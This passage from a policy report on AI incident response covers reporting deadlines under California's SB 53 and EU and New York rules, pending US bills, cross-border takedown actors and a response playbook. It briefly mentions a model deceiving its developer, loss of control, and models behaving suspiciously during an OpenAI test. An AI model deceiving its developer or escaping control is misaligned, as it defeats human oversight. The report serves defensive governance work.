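Other responders can't act on an incident they haven't heard about. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Zhang and colleagues compare SB 53's deadlines with those in a New York law and in the EU's voluntary code of practice. The last column of the table below shows when a report would have been due if each rule had applied to the Hugging Face incident and the reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI found the link.

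| Rule | Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 21 July |
| EU code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 22 July |
| New York, safety incidents | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July |
| California, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 4 August |

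All of these reports would have come too late to help Hugging Face. If the deadlines had been counted from the alarm on 27 June, a 72-hour report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the break-in, but California's 15-day report would not have been due until 12 July, the day after it.

OpenAI may not have had to report the incident to California. The law's definition of a reportable incident covers unauthorised transfer of weights and loss of control, but only if they cause death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only in some circumstances. A thief could therefore copy a dangerous model's weights, and the law might not require a report until somebody was hurt. By then, responders would have missed their best chance to limit the spread.

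Reports also reach few of the people who could use them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that California's officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. That list doesn't include hosting sites, cloud companies or foreign governments. The public can't request the reports, and the state won't publish its first summary until 2027, according to CalMatters (2025). Secrecy protects details that attackers could use, but a short private warning to the main hosts wouldn't have to reveal them.

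A company also has to weigh the risk that reporting an incident will lead to lawsuits. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is 1 million dollars per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and lawsuits over an incident the company has admitted could cost far more. The EU's code addresses this more directly by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### American powers, existing and proposed

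The US government has mostly relied on companies to volunteer. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of advanced models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains. In practice, the review now works like a licence. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, objects that the government hasn't published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with other governments. If it does, countries could find it harder to test a dangerous model together.

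On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board reviews, and Trump called the terms "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The Super Intelligence Force, a task force, has since told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its own report is due in February 2027. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

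These measures may improve safety at the six companies. But Moonshot and Z.ai haven't signed the accord, and it gives nobody the authority to order a hosting site to remove a model.

Three bills in Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them as they stood on 4 December:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release.
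- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would rely more on outside assessors, with no binding federal safety standards.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, less than half that time, so they could match today's closed models well before those measures began.

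None of the three is law. As of September, no AI bill had reached the floor of the House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Both parties have shown interest, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the timing and scope of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

The bills also focus on developers, mostly on what they do before a release. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act comes closer to what responders would need afterwards. It would ask NIST for guidelines on discovering and tracking AI agents and verifying who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Those guidelines could help a company find an agent on its network, regardless of who released the model.

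### One model in several countries

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model on an American hosting site, a dozen companies around the world rent out access to it, and British testers discover a month later that it can break into well-defended networks. The table shows who could act and how quickly. The speeds are rough judgements, based on earlier cases where possible.

| Who | What they could do | How fast | Where it works |
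|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Remove its page, stop its own service, warn customers | Hours | On its own systems |
| The hosting site | Remove the model and exact copies | About a day, if it agrees | On its site, for users everywhere |
| Companies renting out access | Drop the model or screen requests | Hours, if they agree | On their own machines |
| The European Commission | Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Probably weeks or months | In the EU market |
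| The US Commerce Department | Use export law to limit access to American chips | Days if a rule exists, years if it doesn't | Wherever suppliers obey American rules |
| California | Receive a report and pass it on, if the developer falls under SB 53 | 24 hours to 15 days | Among state and federal officials |
| Chinese authorities | Press the developer to stop publishing | Unknown | In China |

Private companies control the quickest measures, and no single government can give orders to all of them. Export law worked quickly in June, when Anthropic switched off two hosted models after a letter from the Commerce Department, but that letter went to one American company that controlled both. In the example, the British testers who found the danger have no authority over the developer or the hosting site.

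Responders would therefore depend on voluntary cooperation during the first days, and it could easily be incomplete. If each of the seven companies that offered Kimi K3 on its first day had an independent 90 percent chance of dropping a model within a day of a request, the chance that all seven would do so is:

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

If each company's chance rises to 98 percent, the combined chance rises to about 87 percent. An agreement signed in advance could make that much difference, because these companies' lawyers would have settled the difficult questions before the request arrived.

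### What a working playbook needs

Such an agreement should state what triggers it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that the models were doing something suspicious but judged that the test could continue. For a released model, the trigger could be a test result. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together before its release, so hosts could agree to suspend downloads for three days whenever both institutes report that an open model has passed a particular hacking test. This would give people time to check the result, and the suspension would end automatically if they found a mistake.

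The playbook also has to name the people who can act. A hosting site can easily restore a page it has suspended, so its duty officer should be able to suspend one at night without the chief executive's approval. Shutting down a cloud region could harm thousands of other customers, so it should need approval from someone much more senior. OpenAI now specifies who can stop a test and who can restart it. Governments should do the same for their own measures and specify who decides when two ministries disagree.

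Those people need one another's contact details and a reason to share evidence. Out-of-date contact details hampered the group fighting the Conficker worm. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch on 17 July but didn't find the link until 20 July. A standing agreement could commit companies to exchange lists of stolen credentials and suspicious server names within hours of an attack, with legal protection for doing so. A government channel to China would also need advance preparation, because officials could not easily build trust during an attack. Responders should also have a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the networks under attack.

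Defenders should also have their tools ready before an attack. Hugging Face lost time discovering that hosted models wouldn't analyse the attack, but it had the staff and hardware to run an open model instead, which a small hospital wouldn't have. Developers could approve hospitals and their security contractors for trusted access now, and governments could pay for a shared service that runs a suitable open model for organisations under attack. Companies also have to follow Apollo's advice to limit an AI system's permissions in advance, since they can't redesign their networks during a break-in.

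Finally, all of these people have to practise together. In RAND's exercise, participants discovered in two hours that they didn't know what to unplug or whom to call. The next exercises should include hosting sites, cloud companies and officials from several countries, and test real actions as well as discussion. For example, the organisers could publish a harmless model, announce that it is the target of a drill, and ask every host to remove it. They could then measure how long each host took and how many copies were still available a week later.
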